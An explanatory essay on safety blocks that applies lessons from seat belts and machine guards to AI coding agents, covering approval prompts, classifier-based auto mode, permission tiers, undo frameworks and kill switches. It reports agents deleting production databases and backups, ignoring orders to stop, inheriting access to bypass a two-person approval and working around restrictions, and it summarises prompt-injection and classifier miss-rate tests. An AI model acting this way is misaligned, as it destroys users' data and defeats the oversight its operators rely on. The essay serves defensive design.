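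Later research does not support Peltzman's conclusion about belts. In a 2003 paper, Cohen and Einav used the different dates at which US states passed belt laws to separate the effect of belts from general trends. They found that belts saved lives, and they found no significant sign that drivers had become more dangerous to others.

People do sometimes compensate for a safety device by taking more risks, though. A study in Munich compared taxis that had anti-lock brakes with otherwise similar taxis that did not. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and observers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more riskily. A taxi driver can feel anti-lock brakes working on a wet road and use the extra grip to arrive sooner, while a seat belt feels the same at any speed.

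James Hedlund makes much the same distinction in *Risky Business* (2000), his review of this research. People are more likely to compensate when they notice the device, when it changes something that matters to them, when they have a reason to take more risk and when they are free to do so. By these criteria, AEB should provoke little compensation because most drivers rarely feel it act, although some may look at their phones more if they come to trust it. A device that blocks the dangerous act itself, such as an alcohol interlock, leaves even less room for compensation because it prevents drunk driving instead of making it safer.

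Safety devices may still work when drivers compensate by taking more risks, but this compensation is a good reason to count pedestrian deaths as well as driver deaths when evaluating a device.

### What keeps a block in use

Tampering can do much more damage than its frequency suggests. Suppose a block would prevent 90% of some harm if everyone kept it, but half the users disconnect it. If the two halves are equally dangerous, it prevents 45%. If the half who disconnect it cause 80% of the harm, it prevents only 18%, and a warning that nobody bothers to silence might do better. American drivers show the pattern. In 2002 about a quarter of them went unbelted, but in high-speed fatal crashes the figure was nearly 60%. (Some of that difference arises because belts keep crashes from being fatal.)

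People are most likely to accept a block that rarely interrupts someone who is doing nothing wrong. AEB and the saw brake come close to meeting this standard, but the 1974 interlock stopped careful drivers whenever they tried to start the engine before buckling up. Designers can find such problems cheaply by watching how people already do the task. Testing a block in rental cars or company fleets is a poor substitute, because those drivers have less freedom or less reason to tamper with it.

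When a safety device can't avoid interrupting its users, they need a benefit for keeping it or a penalty for removing it. Convicted drivers are allowed to keep driving and risk a penalty if they tamper with the device. Owners of 1974 cars got no benefit in return and could cut the wire without penalty.

A block also needs a legitimate way around it, or people will make their own. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* recommends that every such intervention end automatically after a set time or event, and that the user be able to see when normal operation has resumed. New York's 15-second button and the lathe's setup mode both fit this description, but a magnet taped to a guard switch does not, because it stays there until somebody remembers to remove it.

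## Blocking the actions of AI agents

Many programmers now work with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. These agents usually prompt the user for approval before doing anything risky, but a user who gets tired of answering can turn off these prompts, much as a worker can defeat a guard switch by taping a magnet to it.

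The model only writes a request, called a *tool call*, and an ordinary program carries it out. That program can first check each request, then allow it, deny it or ask a person. Because the request describes the action in writing, the program doesn't need a camera to detect the action in advance. It still has to work out what the action will affect and whether the user wanted it.

### One deletion and two kinds of check

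In April 2026 PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, lost the live production database its customers relied on. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as writing that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

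Suppose the program that runs the agent's tool calls shows an employee the command before a call like this and asks them to approve or reject it. The prompt is a hard stop for the agent, which can't lift the block alone, but a decision aid for the employee. The database survives only if the employee reads the command, understands it and rejects it.

Now suppose the program is a blocking device, which denies the call automatically. The agent receives a refusal instead of a result, and nobody has to read anything. The device works only if it detects that the call would delete something important, and it could also stop an employee who wants to retire an old database. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents, likewise lists confirming the user's goal and preventing harm as separate capabilities.

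### How people respond to approval prompts

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't show how many prompts they approve without reading, because most requests are safe. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who read every prompt and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

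An experiment gives better evidence. Its 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in a test environment, without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

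The testers were probably less careful because none of their own data was at risk, although they knew they were being evaluated. Still, the gap is very large, and human review would have added little to the classifier. People rejected six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

People tend to ignore a prompt that appears before hundreds of routine commands, as they would a warning light that is almost always on. They pay more attention to rarer and more meaningful questions. For example, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of those users probably just wanted a different approach, but they must have looked at the plan to decide that.

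Many users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Rules and classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for many users. This mode replaces most of these prompts with automatic checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps. The program first allows tools on a fixed list of those that can't change anything, such as tools that read or search files. It then allows edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review them and restore an earlier version. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model.

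Fixed rules are predictable, and a user can read them in advance. But they don't take into account whether the user asked for a particular deletion. The classifier compares each action with the user's messages. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only local copies.

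The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. A false block therefore usually requires one retry. The classifier should never approve actions in a few categories, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

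The published tests cover several versions of the classifier.

| Test | Dangerous actions stopped | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 83% | |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% | |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | | 0.4% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 89% | |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after fixes | 93% | |

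The 52 real actions are the most relevant sample but also the smallest. The classifier missed about nine of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

The classifier has a quick, strict first stage and a second stage that reconsiders only what the first flagged. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5% of legitimate ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. By the cost formula, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, adding the second stage is worthwhile unless a harm is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. Losing a production database is surely worse than 780 retries. But at the first stage's 8.5% rate, false blocks alone would bring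 a session to its limit of 20 denials after about 235 actions, and the user would be back to clicking through prompts. It may be best to use only the first stage for deletions and both stages for everything else.

Results from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions would include a denial even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

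Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

Another test covered *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without the permission checks, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The effect of a check is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time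 when it had full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic review, which OpenAI has since updated.

### Tiers, limits and delays

Designers can also choose a check based on how easily someone could undo the action. Tang and colleagues divide an agent's permissions into five tiers. The last column below shows one way to match checks to these tiers.

| Tier | Example | How to undo it | Possible check |
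|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up a booking | Nothing to undo, unless the data leak | Allow |
| Drafting | Write a script that deletes old bookings, but don't run it | Discard the script | Allow |
| Reversible change | Mark old bookings as archived | Remove the mark | Allow and log |
| External communication | E-mail customers | Send a correction, at best | Classifier or approval |
| Irreversible commitment | Delete the database and every backup | None | Deny, or require approval and a delay |

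Tang and colleagues would also tie each permission to a particular object, purpose and period. An agent might have permission to change the test database, for one task, until the end of the day.

A command's tier can depend on the circumstances. For example, deleting a database is reversible if a good copy exists elsewhere. Before a command that could discard a programmer's work, auto mode therefore checks whether the project has changes that aren't saved in its version history.

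Unlike a classifier, a spending limit caps the loss without judging the purchase. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 reported incidents involving AI agents. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his stored card. A limit of $20 per purchase would have stopped this. A limit of $100 a day would have allowed the purchase but kept the agent from spending more than $100 that day, however badly it misunderstood him. Pain pumps combine both kinds of limit, one on each dose and one on the total.

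Delays give people time to notice a mistake. PocketOS eventually got its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway then broadened a policy of waiting 48 hours before deletions become final. Such a delay works well for a missing production database, because customers complain within minutes. It would help much less if an agent deleted old tax records that nobody opens until the following spring.

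A safeguard can also send a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic's safeguards did with some requests when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A researcher whose harmless question mistakenly triggers the safeguard then gets a poorer answer rather than none. This approach suits requests that are dangerous only when a very capable model answers them. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because a weaker model can also delete a database.

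### Undoing what an agent has done

If people could undo every action, they would need far fewer blocks. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that business software has used for decades. RAC logs every tool call and pairs each tool with a *compensating action* that reverses its effects. For example, it pairs booking a flight with cancelling it, and gets the confirmation number for the cancellation from the log.

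If an agent books a flight and a hotel but the car rental then fails, RAC first retries the rental, then looks for an alternative. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log, cancelling the hotel and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. RAC then reports to the agent what it has undone, so that the agent doesn't, for instance, charge the customer a fee for a cancelled trip.

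Developers can specify the pairs, or a tool's maker can include them in the tool's description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to guess them.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC in simulations. On customer-service tasks for an airline, an agent with RAC succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for a similar agent without it. On telecom tasks, the figures were 99% and 45%. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. The agent with RAC did this in two of three runs, and the agent without it never did. With a more powerful model, the agent with RAC failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to explain the difference, but they show that recovery can fail.

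RAC would probably not have rescued PocketOS. It undoes actions when a tool reports an error or a user-defined check finds a problem, but the deletion worked as the command specified. Starting the recovery by hand would probably have failed too, because the compensating action for a deletion is to restore a copy, and the agent had deleted the backups along with the database.

Many actions can't be fully undone. Once a customer has seen a leaked password or read an e-mail, nobody can reverse that, and cancelling a flight may leave the traveller with a fee. RAC also rolls back everything in the log, including steps that were worth keeping.

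Its most worrying assumption is that a tool without a known compensating action has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a "print" command, which has no "unprint". If RAC raised an error whenever an agent printed something, it would disrupt ordinary work. But a tool may lack an undo either because it changes nothing or because its effects can't be reversed, and tools with irreversible effects most need a block. Perera and colleagues suggest letting the user or a language model decide which tools have side effects, but leave this for later work.

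### Can anyone measure a guardrail?

Developers often call checks on AI systems "guardrails". The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), which announces a white paper, asks whether this idea is too simple and how safety engineering could help make risk controls for AI more specific. Staff at the digital agency dxw debated the word in *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026). One objection was that a physical guardrail is fairly predictable, and when it fails, people can usually see the damage and where the rail gave way. Its strength is also much easier to measure than that of an AI guardrail.

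Engineers test a motorway barrier by driving a vehicle of known weight into it at a known speed and angle. A barrier that holds a lorry will normally hold a car too, so a few severe tests support conclusions about many milder crashes, and a strengthened barrier will usually still stop the cars it stopped before. Attacks on a classifier can't be ranked by severity in this way. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier against Apollo's attacks, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate test set, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

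Developers can measure a classifier's performance statistically, as Anthropic did, which helps them compare two versions. But like the figures for learned monitors in machines, the results hold only for inputs similar to those in the test. Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, and Anthropic warns that this figure should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic.

Another reply is to assess the whole system instead of the guardrail alone. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, proposes a way to build a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a database, the case could cover the classifier, the agent's permissions, the backups and how long they take to restore. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of harmful deletions and restoring a backup fails 5% of the time. If the two failures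 are independent, fewer than one in 100 harmful deletions would be permanent. A good safety case would have to test that assumption, which was false at PocketOS, where one call removed both the database and the backups.

Designers can also rely more on checks whose strength they can verify. If an agent's account lacks permission to delete anything, an engineer can confirm this by reading the settings and trying a deletion. The block doesn't depend on how the agent phrases the command or how convincing its reasons are.

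### Blocking a route and limiting reach

Telling an agent not to do something is the weakest way to restrict it because the instruction, like one of Norwood's "Don't" signs, doesn't block the action. Wang and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database even though he had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

A check on one command covers only one route to a harmful outcome. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A rule against deletion commands in the terminal, for example, wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a production database through the cloud provider. Limiting what the agent can reach would block both routes, because an agent whose credentials work only on a test copy can't delete the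 production database.

PocketOS had no such limit. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent had production-level access to Railway's systems. Railway already had a 48-hour delay but broadened it after the deletion, which suggests that the delay hadn't covered the route the agent used.

A sound approval rule can fail in the same way. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems. Wang and colleagues report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro, while fixing a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the approval step and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Any powerful credential within an agent's reach can let it bypass a safeguard, just as a duplicate key can in a factory's trapped-key system.

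An isolated environment, or *sandbox*, can keep an agent away from production systems, but someone has to reconfigure it for each new capability, and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. An agent that can't reach the production database also can't repair it. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent a copy for everyday work and grant it access to the real database for a specific repair, without permission to delete backups. A person would then approve a few important requests for access instead of hundreds of commands.

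### Kill switches

In 2026 US politicians debated a different device, the AI "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes it as a way to rapidly shut down processes that seem to be contributing to a harmful event already under way. California's governor issued an executive order in September to advance one, and members of Congress introduced bills. Some of the proposals would let government officials order a shutdown.

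A kill switch shuts down the whole agent in an emergency rather than blocking a single action. Nobody could have used one in time to save PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted it in nine seconds, and shutting the agent down afterwards would not have restored the data. However, a check on tool calls cannot stop an agent that has escaped to a computer that doesn't run the check. Someone would then have to cut off that computer's power or network connection.

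Kill switches can work at many levels, from the network to the chips, and can be narrow or broad at each level. A network operator could block one address or many, and a data centre could disconnect one chip or shut down entirely. A broad shutdown is more likely to stop an agent whose location is uncertain, but it also stops the legitimate work of everyone else using the same equipment.

The company that built the AI may not control the switch that would stop an incident. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, what action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to reach them. They would also need a way to verify that the action had worked.

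The switch must also work without the agent's cooperation. Wang and colleagues describe an agent built on the OpenClaw software that began deleting e-mails in bulk from a user's Gmail inbox and kept going despite repeated commands to stop.
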